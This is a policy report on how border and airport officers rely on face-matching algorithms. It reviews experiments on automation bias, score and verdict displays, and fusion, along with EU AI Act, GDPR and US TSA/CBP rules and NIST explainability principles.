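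People relied on the algorithm most when the faces were difficult. Its correct answers helped most, and its wrong answers did the most damage, on pairs that people found hard unaided. Wrong answers also made people less accurate on easy pairs. Carragher and Hancock tested an algorithm that was wrong only on pairs that at least 89% of people judged correctly on their own. They expected the team to do well because the algorithm's mistakes would be obvious to people, but it scored 82.9%, well below the algorithm's 90.5%.

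Edakoth and colleagues advise preferring algorithms whose mistakes people can catch, but the reviewers in their study did not see the algorithm's verdict. Seeing a wrong verdict can make even an obvious mistake harder to catch, which complicates their advice.

The result for the very poor algorithm is more encouraging. It did not significantly harm people's judgements, even when they knew only that it would be right on "most" trials. They seem to have noticed that its answers were unreliable.

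### Trust and skill

Some people gain more than others from an algorithm's help. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024) reports an experiment in which 160 online volunteers in the US judged 40 pairs of faces alone and 40 with a system's answers, which were right 95% of the time. Average accuracy was 82.2% alone and 91.3% with the answers. The 130 people who said beforehand that they trusted the system gained a median of 10 percentage points, compared with 6.25 for the 30 who did not.

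The system made two mistakes in the aided half, and people who trusted it did worse on those pairs. They got an average of 1.06 of the two right, compared with 1.33 for people who didn't trust it. When the pairs carried no label, both groups got about 1.56 right. The difference is small, and the researchers had not planned this comparison. But it makes sense that someone who follows the system more often will also repeat more of its mistakes.

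For this reason, a reviewer's improvement with help is a poor measure of their value. Eight people scored 95% by accepting every answer, which would be a large improvement for most volunteers, but they corrected neither of the system's two mistakes. Fifteen others scored 100% by accepting all 38 correct answers and rejecting both wrong ones. Luck probably played some part with so few pairs, but people who matched or beat the system had also scored higher on their own, 85.7% compared with 79.2% for the rest.

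An agency might want to pick officers who are both good at matching faces and willing to accept help. It would have to test them, because officers can't tell whether they qualify. The volunteers' confidence in their ability was not significantly related to their accuracy, whether they rated their confidence before or after the task.

The evidence on skill is also inconsistent. Mueller and colleagues found that people who did better alone gained a larger share of the improvement available to them, while Carragher and colleagues found a weak relationship in the other direction. Mueller and colleagues also gave people a questionnaire about their trust in AI in general, but the answers predicted nothing. Asking about the particular system seems more useful.

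### A score in place of the verdict

An officer who sees only the answer "same" can't tell whether the pair scored far above the threshold or barely passed it. Mueller and colleagues tested whether seeing the score helps, using 160 pairs of male faces that reflected London's ethnic mix. Only 16 of the pairs showed different people. They used the actual output of a real algorithm, which made no mistakes on these pairs.

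The participants were online volunteers living in London. One group of 54 saw the similarity score, rescaled so that the threshold was 0.5. Another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". Everyone knew that about 10% of the pairs were mismatches and that the algorithm had been over 99.9% accurate on earlier pairs. They rated each pair twice on a six-point scale from "definitely different" to "definitely same", first without the algorithm's output and then with it.

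Sensitivity was almost identical in the two groups and rose by a similar amount with the algorithm's help. Nobody scored 100%, although anyone could have by copying the algorithm. The groups differed mainly in bias. People who saw only the verdict leaned more towards "match" and missed more of the different-person pairs.

Mueller and colleagues think participants came to lean toward "match" because the screen showed that answer nine times out of ten and they learned to expect it. Copying the algorithm's answers can't explain the lean, since it correctly labelled every different-person pair a mismatch. The lean appeared even in participants' first ratings, before they saw the answer for that pair, and it was already strong in the first 40 pairs. So asking people to judge first did not fully protect them from the machine's influence, because they had seen its answers to all the earlier pairs.

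The evidence that the verdict caused the lean is weaker. A third group of 111 people rated the same faces without any computer output, and their bias did not differ significantly from that of the verdict group. The score may therefore have reduced a lean that people would have shown anyway because mismatches were rare. The experiments also ran one after another, without random assignment to the groups, so some of the difference could come from who took part.

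The score had a clearer effect on confidence. To measure it, the researchers divided each change in rating by the largest change still possible. If r₁ is the first rating and r₂ the second,

change = (r₂ − r₁) / (6 − r₁) when the rating rises

change = (r₂ − r₁) / (r₁ − 1) when it falls

Someone who moves from 4 ("guess same") to 5 ("think same") has made half of the possible change and gets 0.5. People who saw scores made more of the possible change when the score was further from the threshold, meaning the algorithm was more certain (the correlation was 0.68 for same-person pairs and 0.63 for different-person pairs). Among people who saw only verdicts, there was no significant correlation, and their confidence rose just as much for close cases as for clear ones.

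Mueller and colleagues call this overconfidence, but their algorithm was never wrong, so the experiment could not show whether the score would help anyone catch a mistake.

### A score beside the verdict

The first experiments by Kokje and colleagues did include mistakes by the machine. In one of them, 75 online volunteers in Germany judged 160 pairs of faces with the help of FaceNet, a freely available network, which gave the wrong answer for 12 pairs. The screen showed only FaceNet's answer for half of the pairs, and also showed the similarity as a percentage for the other half.

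Seeing the percentage raised people's accuracy by 1.13 points, and all of the gain came from pairs the network got right. On pairs it got wrong, they did slightly worse with the percentage than without it, though the difference was not significant. The percentage therefore made people a little more inclined to agree with the network, but no better at spotting its mistakes. They also chose "definite" more often when they saw it.

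| | Mueller and colleagues | Kokje and colleagues | Carragher and Hancock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the score appeared | Instead of the verdict | Beside the verdict | Beside the verdict |
| Algorithm's mistakes | None | 12 of 160 | 2 of 84, added by the researchers |
| How people answered | Six-point scale, before and after help | Six-point scale, after help only | "Same" or "different" |
| Who saw which screen | Different people | The same people saw both | Different people |
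| Effect of the score on accuracy | None | 1.13 points higher | Not significant |
| Effect on confidence | It followed the score | It rose | Not measured |

These accuracy results hardly conflict. An effect of about one point is easier to detect when the same people use both screens, and the other two experiments could easily have missed it.

The results on confidence do look different. Kokje and colleagues suggest that a score on its own makes people weigh the evidence, whereas a score beside a verdict works as further support for the verdict. That is plausible, but the experiments also differed in their faces, their algorithms, how common mismatches were and what they measured. One tracked how far each person moved from a first rating, and the other recorded only the final rating. An experiment that randomly assigned people to see a verdict, a score or both, with an algorithm that sometimes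 erred, could settle the question.

In the two experiments that included wrong answers, people failed to use helpful information in the score. In the German experiment, most of the network's wrong answers had scores close to the threshold. Carragher and Hancock gave their two wrong answers scores of 0.45 and 0.55, closer to the 0.50 threshold than any correct answer, so anyone who had doubted only the closest scores could have found both mistakes. If people don't do this in a quiet experiment, an officer with a queue probably won't either. An automatic warning for scores near the threshold would not depend on the officer noticing them.

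A border agency would also struggle to show an officer the score without the verdict. An officer watching a gate can tell the verdict from whether the gate opens. At a staffed desk, the screen could show only the score, but the officer would need to know the threshold to interpret it, and could then work out the verdict.

### Stating how accurate the system is

Kokje and colleagues tested how people's judgements change when they are told a face-matching system's accuracy, a figure vendors advertise. They recruited 94 people through German universities and had them judge pairs of faces in four blocks of 48. In three blocks, participants had help from FaceNet, which was right on about 93% of the pairs each time. The screen showed its accuracy as 95% in one of these blocks, 70% in another and "unknown" in the third. Participants had no help in the fourth block.

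People did best on average when the accuracy was unknown, which the paper's abstract highlights, but they did not do significantly better than with an accuracy of 95% (p = 0.84) or 70% (p = 0.22). Carragher and Hancock also found no significant effect of stating the accuracy. With an algorithm that was 92.9% accurate, people gained 7.4 points when they knew the figure and 7.0 when they didn't.

The figure may still change which mistakes people make. In the German experiment, the gap between people's accuracy on pairs the machine got right and on pairs it got wrong was significantly wider when the screen showed 95% than when it showed 70% or "unknown". (The paper reports this interaction in its results but reports none in its discussion.) We would expect a wider gap if a high figure makes people accept more of the machine's answers, both right and wrong. However, no direct comparison between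 two of the figures was significant, and the machine's answer was wrong for only 14 of the pairs.

People told that a system is highly accurate also don't seem to conclude that they could match it by always agreeing with it. Carragher and colleagues repeatedly told volunteers that the system was right 95% of the time, then asked how accurate they would be with its help. The average guess was 81.5%, and almost four in five expected to do worse than the system.

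### Judging first, or asking for help

If a label makes people more likely to agree with it, the obvious remedy is to hide it until they have judged the faces themselves, as Facewise did. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested three ways of delaying the machine's help, again on online volunteers in Germany and with machine answers that were right 92.5% of the time. The best-performing ten per cent of volunteers earned a bonus.

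In one experiment, 80 people either saw the machine's verdict at once or could press a key to see it. When they had the choice, they asked for the verdict on 26.5% of the face pairs. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two conditions. People tended to follow the verdicts they asked for, but they missed some correct advice by not asking.

In another experiment, 77 people always saw the verdict and could also choose to see the similarity score for half of the pairs. They asked for the score 12% of the time when the verdict was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong, so they had some sense of when to doubt the verdict. But they were less accurate on the pairs where they asked for the score, mainly because they rejected correct verdicts.

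Kokje and colleagues conclude that providing scores on request was "actually detrimental", but their comparison is weak evidence for this. People presumably asked for the score when they found a pair difficult, and they would have made more mistakes on those pairs anyway. The analysis accounts for some pairs being harder than others overall, but not for a pair being hard for a particular person.

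In the most promising design, people answered first and saw the algorithm's verdict only if it differed from theirs. They could then change their answer. The table compares this with showing the verdict from the start, using the results for 86 people.

| Share of all decisions | Verdict at once | Verdict only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Overruled a correct verdict | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Accepted a wrong verdict after seeing it | 2.1% | 0.9% |
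| Made the algorithm's mistake without seeing its verdict | – | 1.9% |
| All wrong decisions | 7.7% | 6.8% |

With the delayed verdict, people averaged 93.2%, slightly above the algorithm's 92.5%. This is encouraging, but the difference between the two designs was not significant, so it does not prove that delaying the verdict helps.

Calculations from the published figures also show that when people disagreed with the algorithm, they switched to its answer about 59% of the time if it was right and about 16% of the time if it was wrong. They distinguished good advice from bad much better than one would expect if they simply followed the machine, perhaps because they already had their own answer to defend.

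This design doesn't help when a person and the algorithm make the same mistake, which happened on about a quarter of the pairs the algorithm got wrong. Seeing the algorithm's wrong answer would not have helped the person with those pairs either. But an agency shouldn't treat agreement between the officer and the algorithm as a sign that a traveller is genuine, because an impostor who closely resembles the passport photo may fool both.

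Delaying the verdict is practical only where the officer would compare the faces anyway. At a gate, the machine acts before the officer does. Most of the British desks in Neal's inspection had their own face-comparison camera. At such a desk, the screen could hide the verdict until the officer entered an answer, but doing this for every traveller would slow the queue.

### Combining independent judgements

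Software can also weigh the officer's judgement against the algorithm's. The officer rates the faces without seeing the algorithm's answer, and a formula takes a weighted average of that rating and the algorithm's score. Researchers call this fusion. Kokje and colleagues cite an experiment by Phillips and colleagues in which combining one professional facial examiner's judgements with an algorithm's gave perfect accuracy.

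In theory, fusion works better than showing a person the verdict because it uses how sure each side is. If the two make independent mistakes and the formula gives each the right weight, the sensitivity of the combination is

d′ combined = √(d′ officer² + d′ algorithm²)

The table applies this to the 97.6% algorithm, which has a d′ of 3.96. It assumes equal numbers of same-person and different-person pairs.

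| Reviewer | Algorithm alone | Best possible use of its verdict | Fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average volunteer (d′ = 1.67) | 97.6% | 97.7% | 98.4% |
| As good as the Sydney officers (d′ = 2.6) | 97.6% | 98.4% | 99.1% |

Fusion with an average volunteer removes about a third of the algorithm's mistakes, while the best possible use of the verdict removes hardly any. In practice, volunteers who saw the verdict scored 83.5%, so fusion's theoretical advantage over them is much larger than its advantage over the best use of the verdict.

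Real gains would be smaller than the formula predicts, because some of the same faces are difficult for both people and algorithms. Carragher and Hancock found a correlation of 0.56 between the algorithm's score and human accuracy on same-person pairs. On different-person pairs, where a higher score means a closer likeness, the correlation was only −0.27. Mueller and colleagues also found a weaker relationship on different-person pairs, though they tested only 16 such pairs. This weaker relationship should help in catching impostors, because an officer's independent opinion adds most where it is least correlated with the algorithm's.

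Fusion has practical problems too. The formula depends on how good each officer is, so the agency would have to test officers regularly on pairs with known answers. Fusion also needs an exception for glaring mistakes, because an algorithm sometimes matches two people whom anyone could tell apart. Carragher and Hancock say the person must still be able to flag such a case. Time is another obstacle. Howard and colleagues point out that a forensic examiner may spend weeks or months on a comparison, while someone checking travellers has seconds.

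### From volunteers to officers

None of these experiments on labels, scores and timing tested border officers. The Kent experiments and the German one on stated accuracy used students, and the rest used paid members of the public. Skill may not make much difference, since the Sydney passport officers did no better than the general population on a standard test. Motivation might make a difference, as Mueller and colleagues suggest that officials who know the consequences of missing a false document may be less inclined to answer "match".

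Experience could instead make officers rely more on the system's labels. The Kent students did so after a long run of correct ones, and an officer may see thousands of correct matches in a row. The Facewise trial used working security officers, but its algorithm was often wrong, so it can't show how they would respond to such a run.

Most rejections, by contrast, are mistakes. In the earlier example of 100,000 travellers, 780 of the 790 people the software rejected were genuine. Howard and colleagues expect officers to get used to explaining rejections away. An officer who does that will also let through an impostor the software has caught.

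The Kent experiments suggest how this might happen. Because so few pairs showed different people, 39 of the 48 "different" labels that each student saw in the first two experiments were wrong. Students who were checking the labels got 70% of different-person pairs right when the pairs were correctly labelled "different", and 69% when they were labelled "unresolved", so the correct warning barely helped them. In the part of the third experiment that had no wrong labels, a correct "different" label did significantly improve accuracy. Students got feedback for half of that part, which may also have helped. But if false alarms were the main reason correct warnings had helped so little before, an agency could make its officers better at catching impostors by reducing the number of genuine travellers its gates reject.

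## What the law requires and what deployed systems show

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring that an officer understand a face-matching result. But its main duties do not apply until December 2027, and even then they will probably not cover an ordinary passport gate. In the United States, the Department of Homeland Security removed its face recognition policy from its website in 2025 and did not tell an oversight board whether the policy still applied. Agencies have therefore been largely free to decide what the officer's screen shows. At American airport checkpoints, it shows two photographs and whether the system judged them a match.

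### The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Its most detailed duties concern "high-risk" systems, and most of those duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system. The Act calls the agency that uses the system the deployer.

Under Article 13, the provider has to make the system transparent enough for the deployer, here the border agency, to interpret its output and use it properly. The provider also has to give the agency instructions covering accuracy, known risks and human oversight, but Article 13 does not require the agency to pass them on to the officer.

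The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, requires the provider to deliver the system in a form that lets the officers overseeing it understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. The officers must also be able to overrule the system and stop it.

The table applies the two articles to the disclosures this report has examined.

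| Disclosure | Duty | Qualification in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in tests | Instructions must state it | None |
| Performance for particular groups | Instructions must state it | "When appropriate" |
| Training and test data | Instructions must give relevant information | "When appropriate" |
| Reasons for a result | Instructions must describe any feature that helps explain results | "Where applicable" |
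| Meaning of the output | Officers must be able to interpret it correctly | "As appropriate and proportionate" |
| Risk of overreliance | Officers must be able to remain aware of it | "As appropriate and proportionate" |
| Probability of the opposite answer | No specific duty | – |

These qualifications leave a lot of room for interpretation. A vendor could argue that a verdict, a training course and an override button are proportionate for an officer who has a few seconds per traveller. Another vendor could offer something like the full Facewise screen, which would seem to comply fully even though that screen did not make officers significantly more accurate.

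On a stricter reading, Article 14 would require a vendor to have evidence that officers catch the system's errors when using the screen the vendor supplies. The article begins by requiring that people can "effectively" oversee the system, and an officer who can't spot its mistakes is not doing that. But the article sets no measure of effectiveness, so a regulator would have to choose one.

The duty on overreliance is weaker still, because it concerns only awareness. The Kent students who were told to check the labels knew some were wrong, but wrong labels still made them much less accurate. A notice reading "do not rely on this result alone" might satisfy the article without changing what officers do.

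### Is a passport gate high-risk?

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, and two of its entries could apply to a face check at a border. Point 1(a) covers remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance. It excludes systems whose only purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be, so it does not cover an ordinary one-to-one check.

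Point 7(d) is harder to interpret. As reproduced by SpringLex (2024), it covers AI used in border control "for the purpose of detecting, recognising or identifying natural persons", except for the verification of travel documents. It does not repeat the exception for biometric verification. A gate that "recognises" travellers therefore falls outside point 7(d) only if comparing a face with a passport counts as verifying the passport.

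The argument against counting the face check as part of verifying a passport is that it tests the person and not the document. The argument for is that a passport is of little use as proof of identity until someone has compared it with its holder. Also, according to the Act's introductory text, biometric verification is likely to have only a minor impact on people's rights, and it would be odd to exempt the technique in one entry and cover it in another.

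In the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), issued for consultation in May, the Commission leans towards exempting the gate:

| Use at the border | Classification in the draft |
|---|---|
| Comparing a live face with the photo on the passport chip | Not remote biometric identification |
| Checking the chip, the inks or whether the photo is a morph | Outside point 7(d) |
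| Detecting masks and other tricks, solely to protect a one-to-one check | Does not in itself make the system high-risk under point 7 |
| Comparing live camera images with templates in connected systems to find out who someone is | High-risk under point 7(d) |
| Also comparing the gate photo with a criminal database | Remote biometric identification, so high-risk |

The draft does not fully answer the question, though. When the European Commission puts biometric verification outside the high-risk category, it cites only point 1(a), and all its examples of document checks concern the document itself. The third row of the table is the best evidence that the face comparison is not high-risk, because there would be little point in reassuring vendors about the mask detector if the comparison it protects were high-risk.

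The Commission's draft also describes verification more narrowly than the Act does. It requires the stored face to be on a document or device, or in an encrypted database to which only the individual has the key. The Act's definition has no such condition, so this may just be loose drafting. The EU's Entry/Exit System keeps visitors' faces in a central database that border authorities can search. Comparing a returning visitor with their own record there is one-to-one, but it doesn't fit the draft's description. Until the Commission clarifies this, an agency can't be sure that the exemption for a passport gate also covers this comparison.

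The draft is also inconsistent about watchlists. Under it, a gate that also compares the traveller's face with a criminal database carries out remote identification. But in another example, people entering a fenced event stand in front of a scanner that compares them with a terrorism watchlist, and the Commission considers this identification not remote because they are actively involved. Travellers at a gate stand in front of a camera just as deliberately. Perhaps the difference is that the people at the event have been told about the watchlist, whereas travellers may think the gate is only checking their passports.

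At a border, either search would probably be high-risk anyway under point 7(d). The choice of entry still matters because, for systems under point 1(a), Article 14 also forbids anyone to act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU law can waive this rule for border control if lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

The Commission explains that a system's classification depends on its purpose, which human involvement does not change, so an agency can't avoid high-risk status by putting an officer in charge. The same rule means that if one-to-one gates are exempt, the agency has no duty under Article 14 to help the officer, however heavily it relies on that officer to correct mistakes. Adding a face search to the gate could create that duty, because the Commission treats several AI systems as one when their combined outputs materially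 influence a decision about a person.

The Commission's reasons for regulating border identification also apply to some one-to-one checks. They include errors, demographic bias, opaque decisions, and people's limited time or ability to contest the result. When a gate wrongly rejects a traveller, that person may face all of these problems. The exemption for one-to-one checks is easier to defend when the result is a delay of a few minutes, as it usually is, than in the rare case when an officer accuses a genuine traveller of fraud.

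Even the final guidelines will not be binding. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission plans to adopt them by the end of 2026, and predicts that market regulators will start from the Commission's interpretation.

### When the rules apply

The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to National Law Review, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. As of December 2026, therefore, no officer in the EU can yet rely on Articles 13 and 14, whatever kind of system they use.

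Article 111 of the Act gives AI in the EU's large migration and security databases longer to comply. Components of the databases listed in Annex X, which include the Entry/Exit System and the Visa Information System, have until 31 December 2030 if they were in service before a cut-off date, which was 2 August 2027 in the original text. So even if the face-matching service at the centre of the Entry/Exit System turns out to be high-risk, it could run for another four years before it has to meet the Act's requirements.

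### Data protection and token reviews

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, and its Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Such decisions need a legal basis and safeguards, and those that use biometric data must meet stricter conditions.

European data protection authorities have long taken the view that a token human review doesn't count, so a gate doesn't avoid the problem just by sending rejected travellers to an officer for the final decision. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result, and must consider the relevant evidence. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has a similar test, under which a decision is solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved.

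In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. By analogy, a face-matching result could be an automated decision if officers almost always follow it.

The analogy is weaker at a well-run desk, where an officer can question the traveller, examine the passport, and reach a different conclusion on that evidence. It is stronger where the officer glances at the words "no match" and two small photographs. What the screen shows and how much time the officer has could therefore affect whether a review legally counts as human. Officers normally make no decision about travellers whom the gate lets in, so for them the agency has to rely on a law that authorises the automated check.

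Travellers also have rights to information. In February 2025, in a case about a mobile phone contract, the same court ruled that a person affected by an automated decision can ask for an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. If a face check counted as such a decision, the agency would need to understand the system well enough to explain it. The agency could base its explanation on the vendor's documentation, without showing a heat map at the desk.

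### US policy after Directive 026-11

In September 2023, the Department of Homeland Security issued Directive 026-11 for all its agencies, including the two that check travellers' faces. It required them to test face recognition for unintended bias and to submit each use for internal review. US citizens could generally opt out when the purpose was not law enforcement. Agencies could not take enforcement action on a face match alone, so a person had to find other evidence first.

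The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS Removes from Website Directive on Face Recognition and Face Capture Technologies* found that the directive was still online on 14 February 2025 and disappeared soon afterwards. The department now labels the page "archived content". Its removal does not necessarily mean the directive was revoked. But when the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, asked whether the directive still bound the department's agencies, the department did not clarify, nor did it say whether it planned a replacement. Officers therefore now have no clear departmental rule on whether a match alone can justify action against a traveller.

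The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, also tells agencies across the government to test and monitor "high-impact" AI, train the people who operate it and provide suitable human oversight. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on someone's rights or safety. As with the GDPR, whether these requirements apply depends largely on how much the officer relies on the system in practice. The memorandum does not prescribe what an operator's screen should show.

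### What the airport security officer sees

*Use of Facial Recognition Technology by the Transportation Security Administration* (2025) describes the checkpoint system. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board released it as a staff report because the board had too few members to vote on it. By April 2025, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had more than 2,100 face-matching units at over 250 airports.

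The traveller or the officer puts an identity document into the unit, which reads it and compares the details with the passenger data for that day. The unit then photographs the traveller and compares the picture with the one on the document. The officer's screen shows:

- the live photograph
- the photograph from the document
- whether the similarity score was above the threshold
- the result of the comparison with the passenger data
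- any instructions for extra screening

The staff's list includes no score, confidence figure or explanation. The officer sees the verdict together with the photographs, the kind of display that made people in experiments lean towards the machine's answer. A traveller can decline the photograph, and the officer then compares the face with the document unaided.

If the unit can't match the traveller, the officer compares the traveller's face with the document. The officer does this whether the score was too low, the camera failed to get a picture or the unit broke down. The traveller stays in the same line, and the check usually takes a few more seconds.

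Failing to obtain a picture is very different from comparing two pictures and wrongly rejecting the match. In a 2023 test by the Department of Homeland Security, the system correctly matched 99.4% of all participants, and 99.9% of those for whom it had obtained both pictures. This implies that it failed to obtain a picture for about five people in 1,000 and wrongly rejected about one in 1,000 after comparing the pictures. For genuine travellers, then, roughly five in six failures were due to a missing picture rather than how alike the faces were.

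If the screen presents all these failures in the same way, officers have one more reason to explain rejections away. Separate messages, such as "no photo captured" and "faces do not match", would take almost no time to read. The staff did not mention this distinction when they described the screen.

### Customs and Border Protection

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) mostly uses a gallery search rather than a one-to-one check. Its Traveler Verification Service runs searches like those at the boarding gates described earlier and returns the best match or matches above a threshold. TSA uses the service at ten airports, in lanes where enrolled travellers don't show a document. For those lanes, the service can return up to ten photographs of the matched person, if it holds that many.

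Biometric Update's *DHS expands biometric entry-exit* reports that once the service verifies a traveller's identity, it sends the result to the CBP officer's screen. The public descriptions used here do not mention a score or a warning on that screen. If the service finds no match, CBP usually inspects the traveller's documents manually.

The service is also taking on harder cases. A rule that was due to take effect on 26 December 2025 lets CBP photograph non-citizens whenever they enter or leave the country. Fox 29's *DHS issues new travel guidance for foreigners, green card holders* reports that the rule removes the exemptions for children under 14 and adults over 79. Children's faces change quickly, so it would help an officer to know whether the developers tested the system on children using photographs taken several years earlier.

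The software seldom presents an officer with a confirmed impostor, according to CBP's figures. By April 2025, CBP had processed 697 million travellers with face recognition and detected just over 2,100 people using someone else's genuine document, or about one in 330,000. At 180 travellers an hour, TSA's estimate for manual checks, an officer would work more than 1,800 hours, or about a year, between such cases. The true share of impostors is probably higher, but officers can learn only from the ones they find.

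### A second biometric in Europe

Under the rules for the EU's Entry/Exit System, an officer must check a traveller's fingerprints if the face comparison fails, and must use the face if the fingerprints fail. Fingerprints are more useful than a second look at the same faces because they are largely independent evidence. An old photograph or bad lighting doesn't affect them, and a woman travelling on her sister's passport has different fingerprints from her sister.

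This fallback doesn't cover children under 12, whose fingerprints the system doesn't take, or EU citizens, who are not in the system. It also starts only when the first comparison fails, so it can't catch an impostor whose face the software accepts.

The Schengen Borders Code, which governs the EU's external borders, requires an officer who refuses someone entry to give precise reasons in a written decision, which the traveller can appeal. A failed face comparison alone would be a weak reason on appeal. A fingerprint mismatch or contradictory answers to questions would be much stronger, and the officer can check for both without an explanation of the face score.

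### Why agencies show so little

TSA's main arguments for face matching are that it speeds up checks and frees officers' attention. It told the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board that the software reduces the work of checking 2.5 million travellers a day and lets officers concentrate on the documents and people that raise alerts. The attention argument also supports a simple screen, because anything officers must read for every traveller takes attention away from the alerts.

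The evidence that face matching speeds up screening is mixed. In trials of the gallery search, TSA processed more than 400 travellers an hour, compared with about 180 by hand. But TSA does not track times for one-to-one matching, which most of its units use. The Department of Homeland Security measured an average of 22.8 seconds per person on these units, or about 158 people an hour, which is no faster than the manual rate, although the two measurements may not cover the same steps.

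The full Facewise screen would add two seconds per traveller, lengthening a 22.8-second check by about 9%. If TSA had used it for all of the more than 900 million travellers it screened in 2024, the extra time would have totalled about 500,000 hours. TSA would need good evidence of a benefit to justify that. A message that appears only after a failure would add far less time.

Security is another reason for withholding information, since an impostor might benefit from knowing how often the system fails. TSA treats the exact version of its algorithm and its measured false match rate as sensitive. The public knows only that the rate in a 2023 test was below 1 in 250, a very loose limit for a system that NIST has measured at 1 in 100,000 or better. That risk is a reason to keep the false match rate off screens that travellers can see, but not to keep it out of officers' training.

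TSA could not copy Facewise's list of training images because the vendor, IDEMIA, does not disclose them even to the government. But TSA sets the match threshold itself, so it can decide how strict the verdict is without knowing much about how the software reaches it.

### What the overseers asked for

The watchdog's staff concluded that face matching very probably improves on the manual checks it replaced. In their recommendations on effectiveness and misidentification, they asked TSA for evidence and documentation, not for more information on the officer's screen.

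The staff want vendors to document their algorithms and training data, and they want TSA to publish as much of this as national security allows. They also recommend covert tests in which people try to pass with someone else's document. TSA already runs covert tests at its checkpoints with guns and explosives, but the staff knew of no operational test of how well its officers spot impostors, either alone or with the software.

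In 2021, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that TSA's report to Congress lacked two estimates that Congress had required: how often TSA rejected fraudulent credentials, and how many fraudulent documents conventional methods could detect. Without such figures, nobody can say how much the software or the officer contributes to detecting fraud.

The most basic recommendation is to record what happens after a failed match. TSA's units don't record how many rejected travellers an officer then accepts or how many turn out to be impostors, so TSA does not know how many impostors its officers let through. Staff knew of no technical obstacle to collecting these numbers, and a sample would do if a full count cost too much. At TSA's passenger volumes, even a false non-match rate of 0.2% would send more than 1.7 million genuine travellers a year to a manual check.

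## How to test whether a disclosure is adequate

A border agency can judge a disclosure by its content or by what officers do with it. NIST has published four principles for judging content. To judge the effect on officers, the agency has to count how often they correct the system's wrong answers and how often they overturn its right ones.

### Four principles from NIST

In *Four Principles of Explainable AI as Applied to Biometrics*, Phillips and Przybocki (2020) proposed that a face recognition system should give evidence or a reason for each decision (explanation), in a form its users can understand (interpretability). They also proposed that the explanation should truthfully describe how the system reached the decision (explanation accuracy), and that the system should flag cases outside the conditions its developers designed and tested it for (knowledge limits).

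The paper's one-line definition of explanation accuracy requires only that users understand and accept the explanation. This repeats the definition of interpretability, presumably by mistake. The body of the paper makes clear that an accurate explanation must faithfully describe how the system reached its answer, whether or not that answer was right.

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), NIST's later version, corrects the definition and replaces "interpretable" with "meaningful". It also broadens the knowledge limits principle by adding that a system should answer only when it is confident enough, as well as only under tested conditions.

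Explanation alone is a very weak requirement. Phillips and Przybocki count a confidence score or an image quality score as an explanation, and they don't require an explanation to be correct or even to make sense, so Facewise's percentage would pass.

How much a user needs to know depends on how quickly they must act. According to Phillips and Przybocki, a police officer dealing with a crime in progress needs very little explanation, while a convict preparing an appeal may want every detail. A border officer with a queue is much closer to the police officer. In the 2021 version, Phillips and colleagues give the example of a weather alert, "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", which leaves out the reasons for the warning but lets people act at once. They add that a little more information may help when people have started ignoring alerts, which could easily happen to officers whose alerts are nearly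 all false alarms.

| Principle | What it could mean for an officer with a few seconds | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | A short reason appears, such as "face underexposed" | Check that every referral has one |
| Meaningful | The officer knows what to do next | Measure accuracy and time with and without the message |
| Explanation accuracy | The message names the real cause | Correct the lighting and see whether the score changes |
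| Knowledge limits | The system refers the case instead of giving a verdict | Use pictures from untested conditions and count missed and false warnings |

Phillips and colleagues review ways to measure whether explanations are meaningful and accurate, but they found too little work on evaluating knowledge limits to discuss it. An agency would probably have to design its own test for knowledge limits.

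A screen could follow all four principles without helping officers catch more impostors, because a truthful message about bad lighting doesn't help an officer recognize a lookalike.

### Correcting and overturning

The correction rate is the share of the system's wrong answers that officers change, and the overturning rate is the share of its right answers that they change. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance. Good reliance requires people to tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly.

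An overall accuracy figure can't show whether a disclosure helps people both accept a system's right answers and reject its wrong ones. In an experiment described in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw an AI's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about. Their accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9% when the AI's own answer was right, but did not improve significantly when it was wrong.

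Information can also persuade people without being useful to them. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some people could see whether the AI's separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications agreed. People who saw agreement followed the advice more often, although the AI was right 75% of the time whether its assessments agreed or not. Seeing a disagreement made no difference to their decisions. An agency that runs two face-matching algorithms should therefore be wary of displaying "both algorithms agree", and should check that officers respond when the algorithms disagree.

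If officers answer before seeing the system's verdict, the agency can learn why they miss errors. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes people who keep a correct answer when the AI is wrong from those who switch to the AI's answer. Officers who never noticed the mismatch may need better information, while those who noticed it but then deferred to the system may need a screen that presents the verdict less forcefully.

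The agency should also compare how officers perform when using the algorithm with how the algorithm performs alone. Mishra and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone.

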